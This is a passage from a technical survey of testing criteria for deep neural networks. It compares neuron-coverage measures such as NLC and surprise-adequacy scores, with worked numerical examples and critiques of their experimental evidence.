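Yuan and colleagues object to treating a neuron like a program statement, because a neuron below the tester's threshold can still influence the prediction, whereas a statement that doesn't run has no effect on the result. A threshold also discards most of what the neuron computes, since activations of 0.8 and 5 both count as active. Neuron coverage also ignores how activations in a layer often rise and fall together, in patterns that differ from class to class. Images of a single class can bring neuron coverage close to its maximum, as the digit experiment by Sun and colleagues also showed.

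They drew up eight requirements for a better criterion. Four concern what it should measure: the exact values of activations, how neurons vary together, how a layer's activations are distributed, and where they are dense or sparse. Dense regions correspond to common behaviour, and sparse ones to unusual cases, where they expect more errors. The other four are practical. A criterion should be able to use the training data, run as matrix operations, update with little computation for each new input, and have no settings for the user to choose.

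None of the twelve earlier criteria they examined meets all eight requirements, and none meets the first. NLC meets all eight, as expected, since the same people wrote the requirements and the formula. However, there is evidence for the complaint about settings. On ResNet50, the same 10,000 small photographs added 10,000 patterns of the top 10 neurons but only 1,034 of the top 50.

### From variance to a score

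A neuron's variance over a test suite is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. Covariance extends this to two neurons. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Write a_i for the activation of neuron i:

cov(i, j) = average over the suite of (a_i − mean_i) × (a_j − mean_j)

For i = j, this is the neuron's variance. A layer with m neurons has an m × m table of these values, its covariance matrix. NLC is the sum of the matrix's absolute entries divided by m², added up over all layers:

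NLC = Σ over layers of (1/m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)| over all i and j in the layer

Dividing by m² gives the average size of an entry, so a wide layer doesn't score higher merely because it has more neurons.

In the example network, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) each activate a different hidden neuron, with an activation of 1. Each hidden neuron has a variance of 2/9 and a covariance of −1/9 with each of the others. The absolute values of the entries in the covariance matrix add up to 3 × 2/9 + 6 × 1/9 = 4/3, and dividing by 9 gives the hidden layer a score of 0.148.

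Unlike boundary coverage, the score can respond to unusual combinations of activations even when each neuron stays within its training range. In a two-neuron illustration, Yuan and colleagues started from activations whose matrix entries added up to 13.2. A few outliers within the existing range raised the sum to 13.4, and a new cluster raised it to 14.6. The calculation is also fast, taking 4.4 seconds to score 10,000 small images on the classifier ResNet50, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage and more than seven minutes for the slowest criteria.

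### A score that can fall

Suppose the tester now adds (0, 0), the input that exposed the faulty constant in the example network. It activates no hidden neuron, so each variance falls to 3/16 and each covariance shrinks to −1/16. The hidden layer's score drops by about 30%, from 0.148 to 0.104, even though the new input is the only one in the suite that fails.

Kim and colleagues regard this as disqualifying. They hold that coverage should be monotonic, meaning that adding tests must never lower it, because the earlier tests still cover what they did before. In their example, a neuron has activations of +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) show that a new activation lowers a neuron's variance if it lies within roughly one standard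 deviation of the mean. If the activations follow a bell curve, about two thirds of ordinary inputs meet this condition.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they update the score only when an input increases it and ignore the input otherwise. The score then never falls, but it depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and +5 and −5 are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and +10 and −10 raise it to 62.5, which is 37.5% lower for the same four tests. In the example network, the rule would discard (0, 0) if it came last.

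Kim and colleagues measured this effect on three image classifiers, ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNetV2. They used one version of each for CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and another for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They shuffled each test set 20 times and computed NLC after every shuffle. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Without shuffling, repeated runs gave identical scores.

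So a difference of a few per cent between two suites means little if each was scored in only one order. Averaging over many orders would help, since the standard error of the mean over 20 shuffles was at most 0.24% on CIFAR-10. But it multiplies the computation needed and doesn't make the score monotonic.

NLC also has no upper limit. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, it ranged from below 1 to above 20,000, depending on the network and the data, so a developer can't read it as a percentage or tell from it when to stop testing. According to Kim and colleagues, a coverage criterion has to set requirements that a test suite can meet.

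Yuan and colleagues reject that comparison with ordinary software. They argue that full neuron coverage doesn't show that testing is complete, and that once a suite reaches it, the score can't guide further tests. They therefore set no maximum for NLC and advise developers to raise it as high as they can. This avoids a false sense of completion, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether another 500 images are worth labelling.

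Criteria that divide activations into fixed regions avoid both the falling score and the dependence on order, because a region stays covered once a test has reached it. Kim and colleagues accept that a continuous criterion might also avoid both problems, perhaps by measuring the volume the activations cover, but they expect it to be harder to compute.

### What the sum leaves out

Adding up a covariance matrix discards information about which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues give two matrices for a layer of three neurons, each with a variance of 4:

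| | Covariance of neurons 1 and 2 | Neurons 2 and 3 | Neurons 1 and 3 | Sum of absolute entries | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| Second matrix | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 48 |

In the first, neuron 2 varies with both of the others. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 is uncorrelated with either. NLC is the same for both. Each covariance also enters the sum twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i), while each variance enters once.

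Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant, which is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues. These are the variances along the main axes of the cloud of activations, so the determinant reflects the cloud's volume. It differs between the two matrices in the table. It also increases from 0 to 1/256 when the input (0, 0) is added to the first three inputs of the example network. It starts at 0 because the hidden activations for each of those three inputs add up to 1, so they lie in a plane.

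They offer the determinant as a direction for research, but admit that it takes more computation and doesn't solve the fundamental problems. For a single neuron, the determinant is the variance, so it too would fall from 100 to 62.5. The determinant is also a problem in large networks, because it is zero if any neuron in the layer has the same activation for every input, or if the suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons. A layer of 2,048 neurons would score zero on every suite of up to 2,048 inputs, however varied.

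Adding up the layers creates another problem, because a layer with large activations can dominate the total. In all the networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the last layer contributed over 89% of the score. Yuan and colleagues meant to combine information from every layer, although this imbalance could be defended on the grounds that later layers represent more abstract features. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately or normalising the layers before adding them. Separate scores can make suites hard to rank, since one suite may do better than another on some layers and worse on others.

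The last layer appears to be the output layer, because by Yuan and colleagues' counts, each classifier has exactly 990 more neurons for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than for CIFAR-10, which has ten. If it is the output layer, most of NLC measures the spread of the class scores, and a tester could compute that part from the outputs without recording hidden activations. Finding out whether the hidden layers add anything would require comparing NLC with the same formula applied to the class scores alone.

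### Whether a higher score means a better suite

Nobody knows the true coverage of a test suite, so Yuan and colleagues built suites they believed they could rank. They made noisy copies of 100 images from a test set to create one suite the size of the whole test set and another ten times that size. They expected the real test set to score highest and the smaller suite of copies lowest. The figures below, for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, show how much each suite added to the coverage of the training data.

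| Suite | Images | NLC | 100-section coverage | Top-10 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real test set | 10,000 | 1.03 | 8.52% | 10,000 |
| Noisy copies, large set | 100,000 | 0.47 | 28.37% | 100,000 |
| Noisy copies, small set | 10,000 | 0.05 | 26.96% | 10,000 |

NLC ranked the test suites as expected for all three classifiers on both collections, and for a network that classifies film reviews. Most of the older criteria gave the largest suite the highest score. On ImageNet, ResNet50's NLC was 6,006 for the real images and 113 for the large set of copies. This difference is far too large to be explained by the order of the tests.

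A test on BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class, separates the effect of variety from that of quantity more clearly. For the CIFAR-10 version, 3,200 inputs spread over all the classes scored 654, while 16,000 inputs from half the classes scored 281. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was higher for the second set.

Kim and colleagues dispute the assumed order because two images that look alike to a person can produce very different activations. Noisy copies may therefore be new to the network even if they seem redundant to us. The section coverage in the table fits this view, since both sets of copies reached more new sections than the real images did. Kim and colleagues also argue that diversity and coverage differ, because a varied suite of odd cases could leave ordinary ones untested.

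Their counterexample measures the difference between average histograms of activations, where 0 means identical. The difference from the full test set was 0.00008 for noisy copies of 100 images chosen from different clusters and 0.0114 for copies of images from a single cluster. This is weak evidence about diversity, because a well-chosen sample can match the average of the whole set while containing much less variety.

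Some evidence supports making diversity the goal. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that one measure of diversity tracked detected faults much better than the coverage criteria it examined. But that measure uses only the input images, without any activations from the network under test.

**Adversarial examples.** Yuan and colleagues also expected suites of adversarial examples to score higher than the ordinary test set, because they contain more failing inputs, and with NLC they did. On ResNet50, the CIFAR-10 test set scored 1.0 and examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack scored 2.4. Examples from projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly follows the network's gradient, scored 22.9. These adversarial suites were nearly five times as large as the test set, but size doesn't fully explain their higher scores. A suite of gradient-descent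 examples made from the test images, and no larger than the test set, still scored 8.6.

A high score might reflect the altered pixels and not the errors. To check this, Yuan and colleagues applied both attacks to 1,000 test images without changing the predictions. They expected these harmless alterations to score above zero but below the full test set. Only NLC gave such scores for every combination of network and attack. On ResNet50, for instance, the altered images scored 0.20 and 0.13. However, the test set was ten times as large, so the comparison doesn't show that NLC distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. Showing that would require equal numbers of both. Ren and colleagues made such a comparison on language models and found no significant difference between the two kinds of change in their effect on NLC.

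Kim and colleagues also reject this expected order. A single test that exposes a bug in ordinary software usually covers less code than a large suite that exposes none. They add that altered images can be valuable tests even when the network's predictions don't change, since these images lie closer to the boundaries between classes, where a later version of the network may make errors.

To support this, they generated 101 mutants with DeepCrime, a tool that imitates real developers' mistakes, and counted how many each suite killed. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test set killed 44, and a version with harmless adversarial alterations killed 46. They say this contradicts the ranking that Yuan and colleagues assumed.

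A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better. Even if the altered images killed the same 44 mutants and two more, that would be like getting heads on two coin tosses, which happens one time in four. If the suites disagreed on more mutants than that, the evidence would be weaker still. Kim and colleagues also don't give the size of their altered set, whereas Yuan and colleagues' ranking applied to a set one tenth the size of the test set. Still, the altered images weren't clearly worse at detecting faults, which is enough to make the assumed ranking unsafe as a benchmark.

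Kim and colleagues propose two other ways to compare criteria. The first is to build a sequence of test suites, each containing the one before so that later suites can't be weaker, and measure how much a criterion's score changes along the sequence. This works only for monotonic criteria. The second is to compare the criteria's scores on suites that detect different numbers of real or inserted faults.

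### Guiding the search for new tests

Most of the objections to NLC matter less when it guides the generation of new inputs, because a search can follow increases in NLC without a known maximum. Kim and colleagues concede that NLC could be useful here, though its lack of monotonicity remains a problem, and they consider Yuan and colleagues' input-generation experiment properly designed.

The experiment started from 1,000 test images. The program repeatedly picked an image and changed it at random, for example by rotating it, blurring it or altering its brightness. It kept the result if the change stayed within set limits and raised the coverage score, and it could then change that image again. Each run ended after 10,000 rounds or six hours. For ResNet50, the results included:

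| Guide | CIFAR-10: failing / kept images | ImageNet: failing / kept images |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 8 / 10 | 5 / 6 |
| Top-50 patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

NLC also produced the most natural-looking images on the two standard measures Yuan and colleagues used. On ImageNet, its failing images covered 732 classes, compared with 595 for random changes.

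NLC's advantage over the other criteria is convincing because they all worked under the same limits. Its advantage over random changes is harder to interpret, since the random runs had no limit on how far an image could change. A random search with the same limit would show how much the score contributes. If the last layer accounts for most of the NLC score, a search that rewards only the spread of the class scores might find nearly as many failing images.

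## Surprise: distance from the activations seen in training

Surprise adequacy measures how far one input's activation trace lies from the traces of the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed it in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* because coverage criteria count neurons over a whole test suite and reveal little about a single input. For example, strong activation coverage gives an input the same credit whether it pushes a neuron slightly or far above its training range, while a surprise score distinguishes the two cases.

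The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a layer, run the training data through the network, and store the layer's trace for each training input.
2. Run the new input, and record its trace in the same layer and the label the network gives it.
3. Measure how unusual the new trace is among the stored traces, usually only those of training inputs that received the same label from the network.

The restriction to one label matters because a truck that the network classifies as a cat may have a trace that is ordinary among all the training images but unusual among the cats. Testers hope that the network is more likely to fail on surprising inputs, an assumption that *TopoMap* states explicitly. Kim, Feldt and Yoo add that a test input can be too surprising, since a photograph of a traffic sign is of little use for testing an animal classifier.

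### Three versions of the score

**Likelihood.** The first version uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped curve, the kernel, on each stored trace and averages the curves. The result is high where training traces are crowded and low where they are rare. Write a(x) for the trace of input x, K for the kernel, and N for the number of training inputs t with the same predicted label:

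density(x) = (1/N) × Σ K(a(x) − a(t)) over these training inputs

LSA(x) = −log density(x)

Suppose the layer has one neuron, with activations of 1, 2 and 3 on the training data, and the kernel is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. A new activation of 2 has a density of 0.294 and a surprise of 1.22. An activation of 5 has a density of 0.020 and a surprise of 3.94.

The kernel's width, called the bandwidth, affects every score. The calculation also loses numerical precision when a trace contains many neurons, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo used single layers and dropped neurons whose activations hardly varied over the training data. The self-checking monitor by Xiao and colleagues also relies on densities.

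**Distance.** The second version works only for classifiers. It finds the nearest training trace with the same predicted label, a(t1), and then the trace nearest to a(t1) that has a different predicted label, a(t2):

DSA(x) = distance from a(x) to a(t1) / distance from a(t1) to a(t2)

Suppose a new trace is at (2, 0), and the nearest training trace of its predicted class is at (1, 0). If the nearest trace of another class to (1, 0) is at (4, 0), the surprise is 1/3. A new trace at (3.5, 0) would have a surprise of 2.5/3, or 0.83. On the straight line between the two training traces, the surprise is the fraction of the way to the other class's trace, so it marks inputs near a class boundary. The denominator adjusts for the distance between classes. If the other class's trace were at (21, 0), the first surprise would be only 1/20.

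This interpretation fails in other directions. A trace at (−1.5, 0) is 2.5 away from (1, 0), so its surprise is also 0.83, even though it lies on the opposite side of (1, 0) from the other class. A high score can therefore mean that the input is between two classes or far from both.

**Mahalanobis distance.** The likelihood version compares every new trace with every stored one, which is slow for large training sets. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, replaced the stored traces of each class with their mean μ and covariance matrix S:

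MDSA(x) = √((a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ))

For a single neuron, this is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. For two uncorrelated neurons with means of 0 and variances of 9 and 1, the trace (3, 0) has a surprise of 1 and the trace (0, 3) has a surprise of 3, because the second neuron's activation is rarely that far from its mean. The formula works best if a class's activations form one compact cluster. If half of them lie near −5 and half near 5, an activation of 0 has no surprise, even though no training input produced an activation close to it. A kernel density estimate would show the gap.

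### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage turns the surprise scores of individual inputs into a score for a test suite. The tester sets an upper limit U, divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test's surprise score. With U = 2 and n = 4, tests with scores of 0.33 and 0.83 fall in the first two buckets and give a coverage of 50%. A test with a score of 2.4 would not count because it is above U.

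The upper limit determines which inputs are too strange to be relevant, and the number of buckets determines how much two inputs must differ in surprise to count separately. With eight buckets instead of four, the same two tests cover only 25%. Raising the limit to 4 but keeping four buckets would put both tests in the first bucket and count the third test.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo used 1,000 buckets and chose the limits by hand. For the likelihood version, they set the limit at 2,000 for a digit classifier and 5 for a steering network called Chauffeur, so each bucket was 2 units wide for the classifier and 0.005 for Chauffeur. Percentages from different networks are therefore not comparable. Each input fills at most one bucket, so with 1,000 buckets, 100 tests can reach at most 10% coverage. Unlike NLC, surprise coverage never falls when a tester adds tests, and their order doesn't matter.

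In the first experiments, coverage rose as the test suites grew more varied. Kim, Feldt and Yoo started with 10,000 ordinary digit images and added 1,000 adversarial examples from each of five attacks. Distance-based coverage rose from 46.0% to 72.3%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. As in the DeepGauge experiment, they did not compare these results with the effect of adding an equal number of ordinary images.

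For Dave-2, another steering network, adding 700 DeepXplore images with a black rectangle raised likelihood-based coverage from 30% to 42%. Adding 700 with several rectangles left it unchanged, and adding 700 with changed lighting raised it to 76%. The images with several rectangles may still have included useful tests, since two quite different images can have the same surprise.

### Detecting adversarial examples

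Kim, Feldt and Yoo also tested whether surprise separates adversarial examples from ordinary test images. For each attack, they fitted a simple classifier to the surprise scores of 1,000 images of each kind and evaluated it on 9,000 of each. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial example above a random ordinary image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the distance version of surprise on all neurons, they obtained 0.970 to 0.994 for the digit classifier, but 0.717 to 0.928 for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

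Single layers sometimes did much better, but the best layer depended on the attack. These are results for the likelihood version on CIFAR-10:

| Layer | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative, variant B | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation layer | 0.729 | 0.633 | 0.740 |
| First pooling layer | 0.933 | 0.789 | 0.735 |
| Third pooling layer | 0.635 | 0.998 | 0.562 |
| Deepest layer tested | 0.593 | 0.996 | 0.622 |

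The third pooling layer detects one attack almost perfectly and is only slightly better than chance against another. A tester who doesn't know the attack in advance can't choose the right layer from such a table. The most extreme case was the digit classifier. The likelihood version's AUROC for detecting Carlini–Wagner examples was 0.995 in the first layer and 0.380 in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial examples were on the whole less surprising than the ordinary images.

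In the digit classifier, the distance version depended less on the choice of layer, and no AUROC was below 0.97. On CIFAR-10, it worked best in the deepest layer for three of the five attacks. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) likewise concludes that the distance version benefits more from deep layers than the likelihood version does, and that it has fewer settings to tune.

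These experiments measure whether an image has been altered, not whether the network's answer is wrong. To study errors, Kim, Feldt and Yoo sorted the ordinary test images by surprise and found that accuracy fell as they included more surprising images. This supports the basic idea, but much of the later evaluation still relied on attacks. In their critique of NLC, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object that research on coverage has concentrated on adversarial examples and hardly examined ordinary inputs that cause errors.

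### Choosing inputs for retraining

Surprise could also help developers choose new inputs to train on. Kim, Feldt and Yoo divided the range of surprise, up to the limit, into quarters. They took 100 adversarial or DeepXplore images at random from the lowest quarter, and did the same for the lowest half, the lowest three quarters and the full range. They continued training each network on each sample for five passes and repeated this 20 times. The full range gave the best average result in 13 of 23 combinations of network, attack and version of surprise, compared with about six expected if the range made no difference.

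The widely quoted gain of 77.5% is for the digit classifier under the fast gradient sign attack. Accuracy on the adversarial images was 15.60% after retraining on images from the lowest quarter and 27.69% after retraining on the full range, an absolute gain of 12 percentage points. With the likelihood version and the same attack, retraining on the full range gave the lowest accuracy of the four results, 23.70%.

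Another result suggests that something besides the spread of surprise affected these figures. After retraining on Carlini–Wagner images from the full range, the digit classifier's accuracy was 92.56% with the likelihood version and 13.61% with the distance version. Sampling from the full range should be close to random under both versions, so the accuracies should be similar unless one of the upper limits excluded many images.

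For Dave-2, retraining on any of the samples helped far more than choosing the right range. Its mean squared error on images with one black rectangle fell from 0.421 to between 0.054 and 0.059. The full range was not the best choice for this network on any of the three kinds of DeepXplore image.

### A trial on driving video

Kim and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis version in a 2020 study that tested surprise at Hyundai, on a network that assigns each pixel of a road image to a class such as lane, vehicle or road. They estimated that labelling one second of video by hand would cost 300 to 600 dollars at public prices. To score an image, they computed surprise for a sample of pixels in each predicted class and averaged the results.

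They measured quality as the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, divided by the total area they cover together. More surprising images tended to have worse results. The rank correlation between quality and Mahalanobis surprise was −0.72 for road, −0.61 for road markers, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes, but only −0.22 for the dark areas outside the road, which contain no consistent features. The likelihood version gave similar correlations but processed about 249 pixels a second, compared with 54,980 for the Mahalanobis version.

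Skipping the least surprising half of the images would have saved half the labelling cost. Fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an overlap below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markers. This is a practical benefit on a task closer to real use than digit recognition. However, Kim and colleagues did not compare surprise with the class probabilities that the network already produces for every pixel, so the same saving might be possible without recording activations.

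Retraining gave no clear advantage to surprising images. Starting from 16,750 images, they added images with high, low or random surprise and measured the overlap for vehicle bodies:

| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

Each figure comes from a single training run. Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that high surprise helps when developers can add only a few images, but its lead over low surprise in that row is 0.002. They also point out that surprise measures how far each image is from the old data and does not measure how similar the new images are to each other. The most surprising images might therefore all be night scenes with the same glare.

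### The cost of the comparison, and its stability

A layer of 2,048 neurons produces about two billion activations over a million training images, or 8.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. The distance version searches these activations for every new input. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) rewrote the original program to process inputs in batches and in parallel. On a desktop computer, this cut the time to score 10,000 digit images from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds without changing the results.

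They also tried keeping only some of the training traces. With a third of them, the distance version lost less than 1% of its ability to detect adversarial digits. Choosing the traces at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods, and slightly better on images with realistic corruptions such as changed contrast.

The Mahalanobis version avoids the search but doesn't always need less storage. A covariance matrix for 2,048 neurons has 4.2 million entries, so a thousand classes would take about 16.8 gigabytes, twice as much as the traces in the example above. With only a thousand training images per class, each matrix would also have no inverse. The tester would have to use fewer neurons or share one matrix among several classes.

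**Retraining the same network.** Weiss and colleagues trained 100 copies of one digit classifier to see how much chance in training affects the scores. For each copy, they measured how well surprise separated altered images from ordinary ones. The distance version had an average AUROC of 0.971 for adversarial images and 0.835 for corrupted ones. The likelihood version averaged 0.924 and 0.779, and its AUROC for adversarial images ranged from 0.882 to 0.963 across copies. The choice of bandwidth changed both the average and the variation. A result from one trained network can therefore make the likelihood version look considerably better or worse than it is, although this evidence comes from a single small dataset.

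### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The example network shows how surprise and error can come apart. Suppose its training data include (1, 0), labelled A, and (0.7, 0.25), labelled B. Their hidden traces are (1, 0, 0) and (0.45, 0, 0), which are 0.55 apart. Now consider two new inputs:

| New input | Hidden trace | Network's label | Correct label | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
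| (3, 0) | (3, 0, 2) | A | A | 2.83 / 0.55 = 5.14 |
| (0.72, 0.23) | (0.49, 0, 0) | B | A | 0.04 / 0.55 = 0.07 |

The first input is far from the training data, but its two numbers differ so much that the network's rule still gives the right answer. The second is the adversarial example from the first section, which is very close to a training input that is a B. A tester who labelled the most surprising input first would check the input the network gets right before the one it gets wrong.

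Faulty training data cause a more systematic problem, because surprise measures distance from the training data and so can't reveal errors that the network learned from them. If many 9s in the training set are labelled 1 and the network learns this, a new 9 that it classifies as a 1 will resemble the training images it also classifies as 1, so the error will have low surprise. The same applies to the network that learned to call every building under a clear sky a palace, because a castle under a clear sky resembles the palaces in the training set.

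One bad training example can distort the distance version, as Weiss and colleagues note, because the score depends on single nearest traces. In the earlier example, the new trace at (3.5, 0) had a surprise of 0.83. If the training set also contained a stray image of the predicted class at (3.4, 0), that image's trace would be the nearest, only 0.1 from the new trace and 0.6 from the other class, and the surprise would fall to 0.17. A kernel density is less affected, since one stray trace among thousands adds little to the average.

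### Newer measures

**Local intrinsic dimensionality.** Density alone can miss differences in how a trace's neighbours are arranged. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) gives an example in which an adversarial and a normal point have the same number of neighbours nearby, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. Local intrinsic dimensionality instead estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, expressed as an exponent. The exponent is 1 along a line, where doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, and 2 on a flat surface, where doubling the distance quadruples it.

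Houle, Oria and Xu, in *Efficient Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Evolving Deep Representations*, give a formula based on the distances r1 to rk to the k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / ((1/k) × Σ ln(ri / rk))

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.69. If they are at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is 8.47. The fourth neighbour is equally far away in both cases, so a density based on that distance would be the same. With only four neighbours, such estimates are very rough.

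LidSA, which Guo, Tao and Huang proposed in 2024, uses the local dimensionality of activations as a surprise score. According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, it first selects important neurons by tracing contributions through the network, then estimates the local dimensionality of their activations. Two coverage criteria measure how much of the range of LidSA values a test suite covers. Leaving out unimportant neurons should reduce noise, but activation traces that resemble those seen in training and have a wrong label remain a problem, because the score still uses the training data as its reference.

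**Separating two kinds of risk.** Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, compute separate scores for inputs between classes and inputs remote from their predicted class. Their method, DuFP, takes activations from the layer before the output, scales each trace to length 1, and estimates a density for each class from the distance to nearby training traces. It then computes:

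- ambiguity = probability of the strongest competing class / probability of the predicted class
- atypicality = 1 / density of the predicted class

The probabilities here come from the densities and the class sizes, not from the network's output. DuFP takes the logarithm of both scores, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and ranks inputs by their weighted average.

The traces at (3.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), which have equal scores in the distance version, show the difference. With one training trace per class, equal class sizes and no scaling to length 1, they have the same atypicality because each is 2.5 from the predicted class. But the first is 0.5 from the other class and the second is 5.5 from it. In two dimensions, density falls with the square of the distance, so their ambiguities are (2.5/0.5)² = 25 and (2.5/5.5)² = 0.21.

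Li and colleagues tested DuFP on four image and two text datasets, each with clean, corrupted and adversarial inputs. DuFP ranked failing inputs earlier than every other method in 14 of the 18 settings and came second in the other four. It beat scores based only on output probabilities in all 18. This is better evidence than detecting altered images, because DuFP was tested on finding inputs that the model gets wrong. The results don't show that the older surprise scores work as well, and DuFP still needs labelled training data and the traces computed from them.

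**Doing without the training data.** A tester may have a trained network but no longer have its training set. For this situation, *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) proposes comparing predictions from copies of the network saved at different points in training, and giving priority to inputs whose predictions keep changing. The method doesn't need stored activation traces, but the developer must have kept the intermediate copies.

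## How well coverage and surprise scores find failures

A coverage or surprise score is useful to a tester if it helps to find out what is wrong with a network. Researchers have made three claims of this kind:

- **Failures:** of two test suites, the one with the higher score contains more failing inputs.
- **Faults:** the suite with the higher score exposes more separate faults.
- **Guidance:** a search that tries to raise the score produces better tests than a search that ignores it.

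One of these can be true while another is false. The inputs (0, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2) all fail on the copy of the example network with the wrong constant, but a suite of all three exposes only one fault. A search can also produce many failing inputs because it follows the network's gradient towards errors, regardless of its effect on coverage.

### Why suite size matters

Suppose a network gets 5% of its inputs wrong. A random suite of 100 inputs then contains about 5 failing inputs, and a random suite of 1,000 contains about 50. The larger suite will usually have higher coverage too. Coverage and failures will therefore rise together across suites of different sizes even if coverage has no connection with errors, and the number of inputs would predict failures just as well as coverage does.

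Testing the claim about failures therefore requires test suites of the same size. The DeepGauge experiment did not meet this condition, because it doubled the suite by adding as many adversarial images as there were ordinary ones. Ren and colleagues name *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) as one of the few studies to raise this problem.

A suite of adversarial examples is fairly compared with a suite of equal size whose inputs have similar alterations but which the network still gets right. Equal size alone is not enough, because harmless alterations can also raise a score.

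### Raising coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, made coverage one of the goals of two adversarial attacks, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent. Their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises:

objective(x′) = attack term + size of the change + w × Σ D(activations of the layer, uniform) over the chosen layers

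The attack term is low when the network gets x′ wrong. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how unevenly activity is spread over a layer. Reducing D activates inactive neurons. The weight w, which ranged from 0 to 100,000, sets how strongly the attack favours coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, the method raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% compared with the original images.

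Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks: four digit classifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and two steering networks. Each suite had 100 images, with every class equally represented before the attack. They correlated coverage with the share of altered images that the network got wrong. Using two attacks and four thresholds for each network gave 64 results. Only two were strong positive correlations, which they defined as 0.7 or higher, while 33 were negative and eight had no value.

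The results varied widely between networks. Both strong correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from a digit classifier with ten hidden layers under the Carlini–Wagner attack. A similar classifier with five hidden layers had correlations of −0.23 and −0.18 under the same attack and at the same thresholds. For the CIFAR-10 classifier ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59. Coverage may therefore be moderately informative for some networks, but a tester would first need many failing inputs to find out whether a given network is one of them.

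The attacks also became less successful as the weight on coverage increased. On average, 65% of the altered images fooled the network at a weight of 0, 53% at a weight of 1 and 35% at a weight of 100,000. This counts against the guidance claim, but it doesn't show that high coverage itself makes a suite worse. The attack can change the image only slightly, and almost any second goal would leave less of that change for fooling the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation, and they do not call neuron coverage useless.

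Raising coverage also had side effects. Of 64 results, only one showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and how natural the images looked, and only three showed one between coverage and how evenly the predicted labels were spread. An experiment with 300 digit images, 30 of each digit, suggests why the labels became uneven. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making an image look like an 8 to the network is an easy way to raise coverage. When the researchers altered the 300 images to raise coverage by about 40%, the network classified 45% of them as 8s.

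Harel-Canada and colleagues also generated tests with DeepXplore's published program and again found no strong positive correlation. Many of the generated driving images were completely white but kept their original steering labels. A white image doesn't show which way to steer, so some of the failures that DeepXplore reports on driving data may not be errors.

### Earlier doubts, and the case for coverage

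Other researchers had already questioned the link. Dong and colleagues put their result in the title of a 2019 paper, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Robustness here means that a network still gives the right answer when someone slightly alters the input. Yan and colleagues examined coverage and model quality in 2020, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) followed up their work. Ren and colleagues list all three papers among the critical analyses of coverage. One objection in such analyses is that some coverage criteria correlate too little with model quality.

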